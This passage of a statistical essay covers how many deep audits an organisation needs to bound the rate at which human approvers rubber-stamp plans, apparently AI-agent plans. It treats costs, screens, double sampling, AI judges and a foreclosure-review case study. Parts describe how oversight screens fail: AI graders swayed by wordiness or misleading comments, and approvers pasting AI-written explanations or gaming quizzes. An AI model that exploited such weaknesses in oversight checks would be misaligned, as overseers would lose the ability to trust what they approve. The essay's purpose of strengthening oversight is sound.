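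This addresses the worry about an optimistic prior, but the classical minimum of 59 audits still applies, so the number can't fall to 39. An organisation whose approvals protect other people, such as customers whose records a migration might delete, should keep that minimum and use earlier results to choose an efficient plan. For example, after several quarters with a rate near 1%, it could expect Wald's test to take about 113 audits instead of 181. For an internal check between full audits, where a mistaken pass would last only until the next quarter, a discounted prior and 39 audits may be enough.

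## What the price of a deep audit does to the number

An organisation needs 59 clean deep audits to show that its rubber-stamping rate is below 5%, whether each audit takes an expert an hour or a week. But the price of an audit limits how many the organisation can afford and affects how many are worth paying for, and both numbers can be well below 59.

### What a fixed budget can show

If an organisation has a budget of *B* expert days and each audit costs *c* days, it can do *n* = *B*/*c* audits. By the rule of three, the upper bound after *n* clean audits is about 3/*n*, so the best bound the budget can provide is about

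3*c*/*B*.

Doubling the time each audit takes therefore roughly doubles the bound. With 20 expert days, the organisation can do 20 one-day audits, and if all are clean the exact bound is 13.9%. If each audit takes two days, it can do ten, and the bound with no failures is 25.9%. One failure would raise these bounds to 21.6% and 39.4% respectively.

| Clean audits | Upper bound at 95% confidence | A decision this could support |
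|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | Let approvals continue while the audits go on |
| 10 | 25.9% | Put off emergency retraining for all 40 approvers |
| 20 | 13.9% | Rely on approvals a little, with experts also reviewing most plans |
| 30 | 9.5% | Rely on approvals moderately, with experts reviewing every dangerous plan |
| 59 | 5.0% | State that the organisation meets its tolerable rate |

The first three rows also rule out the planning values suggested earlier, since five clean audits rule out a rate of 60%, ten rule out 40%, and 20 rule out 20%. The next 39 audits lower the bound by only nine percentage points, from 14% to 5%. They are worth doing if the organisation would act differently at 5% than at 14%. If it has experts review every plan anyway, it may have no use for them.

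If an organisation can afford only 20 audits and all are clean, reporting a bound of 14% at the usual 95% confidence is more informative than reporting 5% at 64% confidence. The organisation could also combine several quarters. If it does 20 audits a quarter and all are clean for three consecutive quarters, the 60 audits put the average rate over the nine months below 5% at 95% confidence, provided each quarter has about the same number of approvals. Stopping early and using a cheap screen can also make a budget go further.

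Twenty audits are still enough to expose a serious problem. If the true rate is 40% and every verdict is correct, they have a 98% chance of showing that the rate is above 5%.

### How many audits are worth buying

Economists would choose the number of audits by adding the cost of the audits to the cost of being wrong, then finding the number that makes the total as small as possible. The variance of an estimated rate, which is its average squared error, is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a large set of approvals. If *K* is the cost attached to each unit of squared error, the total is

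*c*·*n* + *K*·*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The first term rises with the number of audits and the second falls. The total is lowest where its slope, *c* − *K*·*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*², is zero, which gives

*n* = √(*K*·*p*(1 − *p*)/*c*).

The number of audits is inversely proportional to the square root of the price, so quadrupling the price halves the number. Spending on audits still doubles, because the organisation buys half as many at four times the price.

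Using the formula requires a value for *K*. Suppose the organisation uses its estimated rate to decide how many plans experts should review a second time. Suppose also that an error of ten percentage points in the estimate wastes 40 expert days, either on needless reviews or on repairing damage that reviews would have prevented. The squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, so *K* is 40/0.01, or 4,000. If the true rate is 20% and each audit takes one expert day, the best number of audits is √(4,000 × 0.16), or about 25.

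| Cost of being ten points out | Audits at a quarter of a day each | At one day | At four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 expert days (*K* = 400) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 expert days (*K* = 4,000) | 51 | 25 | 13 |
| 400 expert days (*K* = 40,000) | 160 | 80 | 40 |

Few organisations could confidently say which row they are in. They can estimate the cost of needless reviews from salaries, but the cost of too few reviews includes the damage from plans that nobody understood, which may be rare and very large. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, argued in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that no one can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the future business lost. He accepted that cost-benefit analysis has important uses, but suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control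 in 1949 if they had relied on such analysis.

Moderate mistakes about *K* add little to the total cost, however. If the organisation estimates *K* at four times its true value, it does twice as many audits as it should, and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. If its estimate is 100 times the true value, it does ten times as many audits as it should, at about five times the minimum cost.

We can also use the formula to find how large *K* must be to justify a given number of audits. If the true rate is 5% and each audit takes one expert day, 59 audits are the best number only if *K* is about 73,000. An estimate off by ten percentage points would then lose about 730 expert days, or more than three years of one person's work. A manager who finds that figure absurd has reason to question whether the 5% limit is worth proving. But if the manager thinks a bad database migration could easily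 waste that much time, that is a reason to fund the audits.

The formula has weaknesses beyond the uncertainty in *K*. It weights underestimates and overestimates equally, although missing widespread rubber-stamping is probably the worse mistake. It also gives fewer audits as the rate approaches zero, and none at zero, but the organisation cannot know that its rate is zero without auditing. With *K* at 4,000 and a rate of 5%, it gives 14 audits, and even if all 14 were clean, the upper bound on the rate would be 19%. An organisation that has promised a customer or regulator a 5% limit still needs 59 audits.

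### Fewer deep audits or more shallow ones

An organisation may be able to lower the price by making each audit shorter. A shorter audit will usually miss more approvals given without understanding, so its sensitivity will be lower. But the organisation can do more of them. If no audit ever fails an approver who understood the plan, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p* × sensitivity)^*n*.

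Suppose the budget is 20 expert days and 5% of plan approvals are given without understanding. Twenty full-day audits with a sensitivity of 0.95 have a 62% chance of finding at least one such approval. Eighty quarter-day audits with a sensitivity of 0.5 have an 87% chance.

The short audits do better because they provide more sensitivity per day. Four of them fit into one day and together are about twice as likely to find a failure as one full-day audit. They would keep some advantage as long as each one's sensitivity was above about 0.24. Bounding the rate at 5% takes 62 days with full-day audits, all 62 of them clean, but 30 days with quarter-day audits, all 119 of them clean.

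False failures can reverse this. If 1% of people who understood their plans fail a quarter-day audit, 80 audits will produce at least one failure in a faultless organisation 55% of the time, so the organisation needs more than one failure before raising the alarm. In the table below, the alarm is set at the lowest number of failures that a faultless organisation would reach at most 5% of the time. That number is in brackets after the chance of an alarm at a true rate of 5%.

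| Use of 20 expert days | Specificity 1 | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 full-day audits, sensitivity 0.95 | 62% (1) | 32% (2) | 12% (4) |
| 80 quarter-day audits, sensitivity 0.5 | 87% (1) | 52% (3) | 22% (8) |

The short audits still do better when both kinds have the same specificity, though at 0.95 most of their advantage comes from the full-day alarm being stricter than necessary. A faultless organisation would reach four failures in 20 full-day audits only 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% for eight failures in 80 short ones.

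In practice, a shorter audit is also likely to produce more false failures, since an approver who explains things slowly has less time to recover from a bad start. If specificity is 0.99 for full-day audits and 0.95 for quarter-day audits, the full-day audits raise the alarm 32% of the time and the quarter-day audits only 22%, so the shorter audits lose their advantage.

The organisation can recover most of it by giving a full-day audit to everyone who fails a short one. With the same error rates, 20 days are enough for 62 quarter-day audits and the four or five full-day audits that follow on average. If the two audits' errors are independent, this combination finds at least one confirmed failure 78% of the time when the true rate is 5%, and raises a false alarm 3% of the time when the true rate is zero.

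The bound from short audits also depends more on an accurate estimate of their sensitivity. If all 80 are clean, the upper bound is 7.4% with a sensitivity of 0.5, but 12.3% if the sensitivity is really 0.3. An equal drop for full-day audits, from 0.95 to 0.75, would raise the bound after 20 clean audits from 14.6% to 18.5%. The sensitivity of short audits could well fall over time, because approvers can prepare more easily for a few standard questions than for a day-long examination. An organisation that shortens its audits therefore has to recalibrate them, which offsets some of the saving.

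### Deming's case against sampling

Deming argued that under some conditions a manufacturer should inspect every incoming part or none of them, and that anything in between costs more. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, explains the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a faulty one. If the factory inspects a share *x* of its parts, its average cost per part is

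*x*·*k*₁ + (1 − *x*)·*p*·*k*₂,

leaving out the cost of replacing faulty parts, which it pays either way. This is a straight line in *x*, so the lowest cost is at one end. The factory should inspect nothing if *p* is below *k*₁/*k*₂ and everything if *p* is above it.

In one of the book's examples, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a repair $30, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, so the manufacturer was wasting almost $0.30 on each circuit, or nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In the other example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and an error cost $500 to correct later. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual error rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

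The 59-audit plan seems wrong when the rule is applied to approvals. Suppose a deep audit takes one expert day and comes early enough to prevent any damage, and each approval given without understanding causes ten days of repair work on average. The break-even rate is then 10%. At a true rate of 5%, 59 audits would take 59 days and prevent about 30 days of repairs. At 20%, they would save more time than they take, but auditing all 2,000 approvals would save far more.

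This calculation leaves out the main purpose of the deep audits, which is to measure the rubber-stamping rate across all 2,000 approvals. Deming's rule is about sorting, where each inspection pays for itself only by removing a faulty item. A deep audit can do that if it happens before anyone carries out the plan, but without a measured rate nobody knows which side of the break-even point the organisation is on. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) separates *enumerative* studies, which estimate how many items on a list belong to a class, from *analytic* studies, which provide a basis for changing the process that produced them. Bounding last quarter's rate is an enumerative study, but deciding whether to retrain the approvers is an analytic problem, and last quarter's bound helps with it only if next quarter will be similar.

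The rule also requires a stable process. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is under statistical control, meaning that its fault rate varies only by chance. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, points out that the rule assumes continuous monitoring with control charts and excludes batches made while the process was out of control. In the factory cases he examined, following the rule saved money, but several factories failed to improve their processes enough to stop inspecting everything. Deming wrote that statistical control is not a natural state for a manufacturing process and that people achieve it by removing the causes of excessive variation one by one. An organisation auditing its approvals for the first time has no grounds for assuming that its process is stable.

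When the rate is unstable, a sample can save a lot of work. Suppose the rate is 1% in half of all quarters and 20% in the other half, and nobody knows in advance which kind of quarter it is. With the same figures as before, auditing nothing leads to an average of 2,100 days of repairs per quarter, and auditing everything takes 2,000 days. If the organisation does 20 audits and examines the rest only after two or more failures, the average falls to about 1,200 days. Each audit now provides evidence about unexamined approvals. Deming's calculation excludes this because it treats the rate as fixed and known.

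### The Independent Foreclosure Review

A scandal over signatures in the United States led to a very expensive review of past foreclosures. In September 2010, allegations emerged that staff at several mortgage servicers, the companies that collect home loan payments and carry out foreclosures, had improperly signed foreclosure documents. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) describes *robo-signing* as employees or contractors automatically signing documents without verifying the details. In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants to examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, find borrowers harmed by errors and recommend compensation.

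About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible. By December 2012, the consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review. They had selected about 300,000 of these themselves, and the rest came from borrowers' requests. Some files had more than 2,000 pages, and a full review took as long as 50 hours. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions, and another used 16,000.

The regulators told the consultants to sample with 95% confidence and 3% precision, but did not tell them what error rate to expect. Eight of the 14 sampling plans assumed a rate of zero, three assumed 3% and three assumed 10%. Some consultants therefore drew about 100 loans from each category, the number needed to exclude a 3% error rate under the rule of three, while others drew about 370. One consultant would investigate further after a single error, another only after five. If a category had a true error rate of 1%, the first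 rule would trigger further work 63% of the time with a sample of 100, and the second would trigger it 31% of the time with a sample of 370. GAO noted that borrowers in similar situations could have received different results.

The regulators did not check the consultants' work closely either. OIG's *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* (2013) reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had not comprehensively tested individual reviews to see whether they were objective and consistent.

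GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that by August 2012 the consultants had cost $1.7 billion and expected to need at least $2 billion more. Together that is roughly $4,600 for each loan they were due to review. OCC staff estimated that the work would take at least another one to two years and lead to about $1.2 billion in compensation. During 2013 the regulators ended the reviews at 15 of the 16 servicers then under review. Those 15 instead paid $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, whether or not anyone had found an error in the borrowers' files, and agreed to provide $6 billion in other help, such as changes to loan terms. Most payments depended on broad categories of borrower and ranged from $300 to $125,000.

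The money already spent had not produced a reliable error rate. At the servicers that settled first, consultants had finished only about 14% of the planned reviews. They found errors that had harmed borrowers financially in 6.5% of the finished files, but those files were not a random sample, because some consultants had started with borrowers' requests and others with their own selections. The error rate could differ greatly between the two groups. Among foreclosures still in progress at one servicer, it was 0.2% in files the consultant had selected and 18.2% in files that borrowers had asked it to review. At another servicer, the rates were 19.3% and 0.5%, respectively.

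When GAO replaced the 6.5% error rate with rates from individual servicers, the estimated compensation ranged from $0.3 billion at 0.6% to $3.7 billion at 23.9%. Each percentage point therefore changed the estimate by about $150 million, and an organisation needs this kind of figure to estimate *K*. Before negotiating the settlement, the regulators had not tested how much their estimate depended on the error rate.

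A much smaller review could have measured the rate. Estimating an error rate near 10% to within three percentage points takes about 385 randomly chosen files per servicer, or 5,390 for the original 14. That is less than 1% of the reviews the consultants had planned. But reviewing only those files would have identified few of the borrowers who were owed money, and the regulators wanted the consultants to find as many as possible. The regulators told GAO that they had not designed the sampling to report error rates. GAO replied that a sample could have both measured the rate and shown which kinds of borrower had been harmed.

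## Using a cheap screen to spare deep audits

A cheap screen can reduce the number of deep audits needed to estimate the rubber-stamping rate, but only if the screen is very accurate or the rate is high. At a rate of 5%, a screen that misjudges one approval in 100 could cut the cost of an estimate by about 70%. A screen that misjudges one in 20 may save nothing, because assuming that every approver understood would also be wrong one time in 20. No screen reduces the 58 clean audits needed to bound the rate at 5%, unless the organisation accepts the screen's accuracy without checking it.

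### Reading time, quizzes and graded explanations

The software that displays a plan can record how long the approver had it open. A very short time is strong evidence that they approved it without understanding it. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word plan takes 12 minutes to read, so someone who approved it after 20 seconds had not read it there, though they may have gone through it earlier in a meeting. A long time is much weaker evidence of understanding, because the plan may have stayed open over lunch, and a person can read every word without understanding the plan. Auditors can therefore use these times to identify some approvals given without understanding, but not to establish that the rest were given with it.

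A short quiz tests understanding more directly, but people can guess. With four questions, four possible answers to each and a pass mark of three, someone who guesses every answer passes 5% of the time. With true-or-false questions, that rises to 31%. The UBACC, the five-minute interview for research participants, is this kind of screen. A quiz before the approval may also make people read more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building deliberate friction into AI agents to keep overseers thinking. More careful reading would be good, but the measured rate would then apply only while the quizzes continued.

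The third option is to have approvers explain the plan in a few sentences and let an AI model grade the explanations. This is the closest of the three to a deep audit, but the grader may respond to features of the text that don't reflect understanding. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 11 AI judges of safety whose verdicts changed substantially when a text was wordier or more apologetic. It also cites evidence that AI judges of computer code are sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. An approver can also ask another AI model to write the explanation.

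There may be no published study that compares any of these screens with deep audits of the same approvals. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from the Romanian consent study, where people's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their scores. This counts against the easiest screen, which is to ask approvers how well they understood. An organisation does not know a screen's error rate until it has tested the screen on its own approvers, and the methods below depend on that rate.

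### Double sampling

The standard way to use a screen is to apply it to many approvals, deep-audit a random subset of them, and use the differences between the two verdicts to correct the screen's result. This method is called *double sampling*. The statistician Tenenbein introduced it in a series of papers from 1970 to 1972, according to Erdem's *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data* (1984).

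Suppose a quiz flags 200 of 2,000 approvals, or 10%, as given without understanding. The organisation then deep-audits 100 approvals drawn at random from all 2,000. The quiz had flagged eight of these 100, and six fail the deep audit, including five of the flagged eight. The quiz therefore overstated the rate in the sample by two percentage points, and subtracting those from 10% gives a corrected estimate of 8%.

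The deep audits alone would have given an estimate of 6%. The corrected estimate is higher because the random sample contained fewer flagged approvals (8%) than the whole quarter did (10%), which suggests that the sample also contained too few approvals given without understanding.

Tenenbein's own estimate uses the same data slightly differently. It takes the failure rate within each group and weights it by the group's size. Five of the eight flagged approvals failed, as did one of the 92 cleared ones, so the estimate is

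0.10 × 5/8 + 0.90 × 1/92 = 7.2%.

Neither calculation requires the screen to be accurate. Even if the quiz were worthless, the differences between its results and the audit results would correct for its errors on average, though the estimate would be imprecise. But the audited approvals must be a random sample of the screened ones, and the organisation must record each screening result before the deep audit begins. Erdem warns that changing the screening results to agree with the audit results would exaggerate the screen's accuracy. An assessor who regrades a quiz after a long interview with the approver would make this mistake.

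Erdem extends the method to three levels. To measure how much land is planted with a certain crop, for example, researchers could classify many fields from satellite images, some of those from aerial photographs, and a few by visiting them. An organisation could similarly record reading time for every approval, quiz approvers on some, and deep-audit a few.

### How many screened approvals to audit

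The organisation has to divide its budget between screens and deep audits. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the best division for a similar problem, in which researchers evaluate an AI model with a cheap, unreliable rater and an expensive, reliable one. The method is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many machine predictions with a few trusted observations.

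Let *V* be the variance of a deep audit's verdict, *p*(1 − *p*), and *e* the share of approvals on which the screen and the deep audit disagree. Let *t* be the price of a screen as a fraction of the price of a deep audit, and *x* the share of screened approvals that the organisation also deep-audits. Each screened approval then costs *x* + *t* expert days on average and contributes a variance of

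*V* − *e* + *e*/*x*

to the estimate. A small *x* keeps the cost down but inflates the last term, because a few audits have to correct many screens. The cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to the product of the two quantities, and it is lowest when

*x* = √(*t* × *e* / (*V* − *e*)).

This holds only if *e* is less than *V*/(1 + *t*). Otherwise, the organisation should skip the screen and spend its whole budget on deep audits.

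At a rubber-stamping rate of 5%, *V* is 0.0475. If a screen takes a hundredth of an expert day, about five minutes, and is wrong on 1% of approvals, the best share to audit is

√(0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0375) = 5.2%.

With that share, the combined method takes 30% of the time that deep audits alone would take for the same precision. Without the screen, estimating a 5% rate to within 2.5 points takes 292 deep audits in a large set of approvals. The organisation could instead screen about 1,420 approvals and deep-audit 73 of them, which would take 88 days in total.

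If the screen is wrong on 5% of approvals, *e* is 0.05, which is more than the variance of 0.0475. The formula's condition therefore fails, and the screen saves nothing even if it is free to run.

The 70% saving is less certain than it looks. If the screen has a 1% error rate, 73 audits would find fewer than one disagreement with it on average. They would find none 48% of the time, leaving the organisation with no correction to make and no sign of how large the error might be. A single disagreement would move the estimate by 1.4 percentage points. The formula gives the average squared error over many repetitions, and the usual margin of error, which assumes a bell curve, is unreliable with so few disagreements.

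### Why a low rate leaves little room for a screen

When rubber-stamping is rare, the result of a deep audit is easy to predict without a screen. At a rate of 5%, predicting that every approver understood the plan is right 95% of the time, and a screen has to do clearly better than that to add anything. The table gives the cost of an estimate with a screen as a percentage of its cost with deep audits alone, assuming a screen costs a hundredth as much as a deep audit.

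| True rate | Screen wrong on 1% | Wrong on 5% | Wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no saving | no saving | no saving |
| 5% | 30% | no saving | no saving |
| 20% | 12% | 41% | 73% |
| 40% | 9% | 30% | 52% |

Screens look much better at the planning values of 20% and above. But an organisation with a rate that high needs only a few dozen deep audits to find that it has a problem, so a screen helps it less until it wants a precise estimate.

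An error rate of 1% is also a very demanding standard. If 5% of 2,000 approvals were given without understanding, a screen could meet it by missing ten of those 100 and wrongly flagging ten of the other 1,900. The screen would then have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.995, both better than the illustrative figures of 0.8 and 0.95 for a full-day deep audit.

Errors in the deep audits also limit the saving. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, deep audits would disagree with the truth on 5.75% of approvals, so even a flawless screen would disagree with them that often. That screen would cut the cost of estimating the share of approvals that fail a deep audit by only 19%. An organisation should therefore improve its deep audits before investing in a screen.

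### Giving the screen less weight

The simple correction counts the screen's result in full and then removes its errors. If the screen is poor, the organisation can count only part of it. In the quiz example, the quiz flagged 10% of all approvals but only 8% of the sample, and the deep audits failed 6%. With a weight *w* on the screen, the estimate is

6% + *w* × (10% − 8%).

A weight of one gives the 8% found earlier, and a weight of zero leaves the quiz out. The best weight is the covariance between the quiz and audit verdicts divided by the variance of the quiz verdict. In this sample it is 0.61, which gives 7.2%, the same as Tenenbein's estimate.

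With the best weight, what matters is the correlation between the screen and the deep audit rather than the share of wrong verdicts. If that correlation is ρ, the relative cost is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√*t*)²,

as long as the screen is informative enough to be worth its price. At a rate of 5% and a price of a hundredth, the weight makes some screens useful that would otherwise save nothing:

| What the screen does with the 2,000 approvals | Share wrong | Cost with full weight | Cost with the best weight |
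|---|---|---|---|
| Clears all of them | 5% | no saving | no saving |
| Misses 50 uncomprehended, wrongly flags 50 others | 5% | no saving | 86% |
| Misses none, wrongly flags 100 others | 5% | no saving | 63% |
| Misses 10, wrongly flags 10 others | 1% | 30% | 29% |

A screen that flags too many approvals is therefore more useful than one that misses half of those given without understanding, even if both are wrong equally often. The weight makes hardly any difference for the most accurate screen.

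The organisation does not know the best weight and has to estimate it from its deep audits. If 5% of approvals fail, 60 audits will find about three failures, which is too few to estimate a covariance well. Choi and colleagues note that estimating such weights from a small number of trusted labels can add substantial uncertainty. A cautious organisation could instead fix the weight in advance, using an earlier quarter's audits. A poor weight fixed this way makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the random audits correct for the screen's errors whatever the weight.

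### A bound still takes 58 clean audits

Most of these savings apply to estimating the rate. An organisation that wants to show its rate is below 5% has to consider the possibility that 100 approvals were given without understanding and that the screen cleared all of them. The screen would then not help auditors find those approvals, so the chance of missing them would depend on the number of deep audits, as it does without a screen.

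A screen can still help an organisation whose true rate is not far below the limit. Suppose the organisation screens all 2,000 approvals, which takes 20 days, and counts every flagged approval as given without understanding, without auditing it. It then has to show only that the flagged approvals, plus any cleared ones given without understanding, total fewer than 100. This gives a valid 95% bound however accurate the screen is, as long as the deep audits' verdicts are correct.

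If the true rate is 3% and the screen flags exactly the 60 approvals given without understanding, the auditor has to rule out 40 more among the remaining 1,940. That takes 139 clean audits, and the organisation is certain to pass. Without the screen, it would pass the 181-audit plan only 37% of the time. But if the screen misses ten of the 60 and wrongly flags ten others, the chance that all 139 audits are clean falls to 47%.

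At a true rate of 1%, a screen with the same number of errors makes things slightly worse. It would flag 20 approvals, half of them wrongly, and clear ten that were given without understanding. The organisation would then need 72 clean audits, which would take 92 days including the screening, and would have a 69% chance of passing. Allowing one failure in 93 audits takes about as long and gives a 76% chance of passing.

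### Auditing suspicious approvals more often

Auditors may want to focus the deep audits on the approvals that look worst. Medical researchers often do something similar. In *Prevalence Estimators in Two-Phase Studies*, Vilagut, Martinez-Alonso and colleagues describe the typical survey of an uncommon disease as screening everybody, then fully examining everyone who screens positive and a random share of the rest.

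When a screen influences which approvals get a deep audit, the audited approvals may not be representative of all approvals. Suppose the screen flags 100 of 2,000 approvals. Auditors examine 40 of the flagged approvals, and 20 fail. They also examine 40 of the 1,900 cleared approvals, and one fails. Dividing the 21 failures by the 80 audits gives a rate of 26%, which is far too high. Assuming that half of the flagged approvals fail and all the cleared ones pass gives 50 out of 2,000, or 2.5%, which is probably too low. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, call this kind of error *verification bias*.

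The remedy is to weight each failure by the inverse of the probability that auditors would select that approval. A flagged approval had a probability of 40/100, so each failure there represents 2.5 approvals. A cleared approval had a probability of 40/1,900, so the one failure there represents 47.5. The estimate is

(20 × 2.5 + 1 × 47.5) / 2,000 = 4.9%.

This weighting is the same as for risk strata, except that approvals are grouped by suspicion instead of danger. Nearly half of the estimate comes from a single audit of an approval that looked fine. If auditors had never examined cleared approvals, those approvals would have had a selection probability of zero, and no weighting could have accounted for them.

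The 80 audits give about the same margin of error as 80 audits drawn at random, but they find 21 approvals given without understanding instead of about four. The additional cases are useful if the organisation wants to retrain people or recheck their plans. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) likewise argues that in disease surveys, efficiency does not necessarily justify two phases if the only aim is to estimate the rate, but two phases may be worthwhile if researchers also want to find cases, for example to treat them.

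Auditors get the most precise estimate by concentrating on approvals where the screen is most likely to be wrong, which are not always the ones it flags. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of an audit should be proportional to the square root of the screen's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which every case gets an audit. If a screen assigns one approval a 50% chance of having been given without understanding and another a 1% chance, and both probabilities are accurate, auditors should select the first about five times as often.

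In one experiment, they estimated how often an AI model preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. Each expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by that model, and a smaller model supplied the cheap ratings. When they could set the audit probabilities from earlier comparisons of other chatbots, this method reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the usual budget. Without earlier data, they first collected 200 expensive ratings, and the improvement was smaller. Two hundred deep audits would exceed even the 181-audit plan. A cheap rater also has more room to help when comparing two strong chatbots than when auditing plan approvals, because the comparison has a far higher variance than a 5% rate of rubber-stamping.

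Dividing audits badly among the screen's groups can produce a larger error than ignoring the screen. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of one AI model's answers to 8,000 test questions, of which 80.5% were correct, and grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. When they divided 200 audits in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, about the same as with 250 audits drawn at random. When they gave every group the same number of audits, the error rose to 4.6 points because most of the audits went to small groups.

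### What tests of AI judges found

The main experiment by Choi and colleagues is relevant to explanations graded by a model. They had eight AI models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. They tested whether humans would need to check fewer answers if they used those checks to measure a judge's error rates instead of measuring the other model's accuracy directly.

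On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, the judge reduced the number of human checks in only six of the 56 pairs, by about 31% at best. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, the judge did not reduce the number in any pair. The comparison favored the judges, because it assumed unlimited free verdicts and the best possible choice of answers to check.

High accuracy did not guarantee that a judge would save human checks. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as using no judge. The judges' usual weakness was accepting wrong answers. On the image questions, GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of incorrect ones.

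Choi and colleagues used the Rogan-Gladen correction, which depends on separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the rubber-stamping rate is 5%, their formula implies that calibrating a screen with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 would take nearly twice as many deep audits as estimating the rate directly. Calibrating a screen with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.995 would take less than a fifth as many as direct estimation.

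Their judges had an easier task than a grader of explanations would. Each question had one correct answer, which a capable judge could work out for itself. A grader would have to decide whether a person understood the plan, and that person may have got a correct explanation from someone else. Mistakes were also common in their data, where even Claude Sonnet 5, one of the more accurate models, got about 13% of the text questions wrong. A judge can help even less when errors are rarer.

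Ham and colleagues got better results by using a test to choose, case by case, whether to consult an AI judge, a human or both. Their method extends Wald's test and, like it, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In one simulation, the task was to determine whether 10% or 20% of items had some property, with a 1% risk of error each way. The AI judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and obtaining an item and getting the AI's verdict each cost one unit.

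When a human verdict cost ten units, the mixed method cost 36% less than using only humans or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. Reducing the risk of error to 0.01% raised the saving to 39%. The mixed method cost the same as using only humans when a human verdict cost two units, and the same as using only the AI when a human verdict cost 50.

A deep audit at 100 times the price of a screen is above the top of that range, but this doesn't establish that an organisation should rely on the screen alone. The simulation assumed that the testers knew the AI's error rates exactly, and it compared two rates that are fairly easy to tell apart. Rates of 1% and 5% are harder to distinguish, because the same AI judge would flag 20.6% of approvals if the true rate were 1% and 23% if it were 5%. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error each way would take about 3,200 screens, and the organisation has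 only 2,000 approvals.

For judges with unknown error rates, Ham and colleagues first have humans check random items until they have enough of both kinds. If 5% of approvals are given without understanding, finding 40 of them this way would take about 800 deep audits.

### Auditing to catch errors

Some organisations may care less about the rate than about catching bad approvals before anyone acts on them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this. An AI system makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and a random share of the others. Each error the expert finds moves the threshold. Errors found in random checks get more weight because they represent others that nobody saw. This is meant to keep the share of errors that escape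 review close to a chosen target.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are worthless or the system reacts to past audits. The gap between the actual share of escaped errors and the target is at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check probability) / expected number of errors,

where the step size determines how far each error moves the threshold. With a step size of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a spot check, the numerator is 20. If 1,000 of the 2,000 approvals were uncomprehended, the gap would be at most two percentage points. With 100 such approvals it could be 20 points, so a target of 20% would guarantee only that no more than 40% escaped. With 20, the bound is 100 points and guarantees nothing.

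Gibbs and colleagues offer a different target for such cases, the number of escaped errors as a share of all decisions. How far that share can exceed the target depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of errors, so with the same settings the excess is at most one percentage point for 2,000 approvals. This guarantee is weaker, because if only 1% of approvals are given without understanding, a method that catches none of them meets a 1% target.

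They tested the method on several tasks, including the detection of unsafe chatbot responses. For that task they used two sets of responses, of which 30% and 21% were unsafe. In one set, the share of errors that escaped was close to the target. In the other, it was slightly above the target for two of the three versions of the method. Errors were far more common in both sets than the 5% that the organisation tolerates. The method also assumes that the expert is always right and corrects errors immediately, whereas a deep audit can be wrong and takes a day.

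Catching most approvals given without understanding takes many more audits than measuring how common they are. If the screen were useless, catching at least 80% of them would require auditing about 80% of all approvals, which would take 1,600 expert days a quarter.

### Using the screen twice instead of auditing

An organisation might hope to avoid deep audits altogether by giving some approvers two quizzes on the same plan and using the disagreements to work out how often the quiz is wrong. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues analyse this idea for medical tests in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (2012). In one example, the disease has a prevalence of 5%, the cheap test is 95% accurate, and a perfect test costs 100 times as much. Repeating the cheap test gave a standard error less than a third of that from the better of two designs that used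 the perfect test.

The calculation assumes that the two results have independent errors and that the test's sensitivity and specificity are equal or have a known ratio. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a quiz. An approver who got the answers from a colleague would pass both times, and the agreement would make the quiz look accurate. The method can also be very inaccurate when cases are rare. In one simulation with a true prevalence of 0.1%, the average estimate was 3.0%.

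### When approvers learn what the screen rewards

A screen's accuracy can fall once approvers know how it works. If the software flags short reading times, they can leave plans open while they do something else. They can also share quiz answers or paste an AI model's explanation into the form, perhaps a longer one if the grader favours long answers. None of this requires bad intentions, since someone with 50 plans to approve may just learn which habits stop the reminders.

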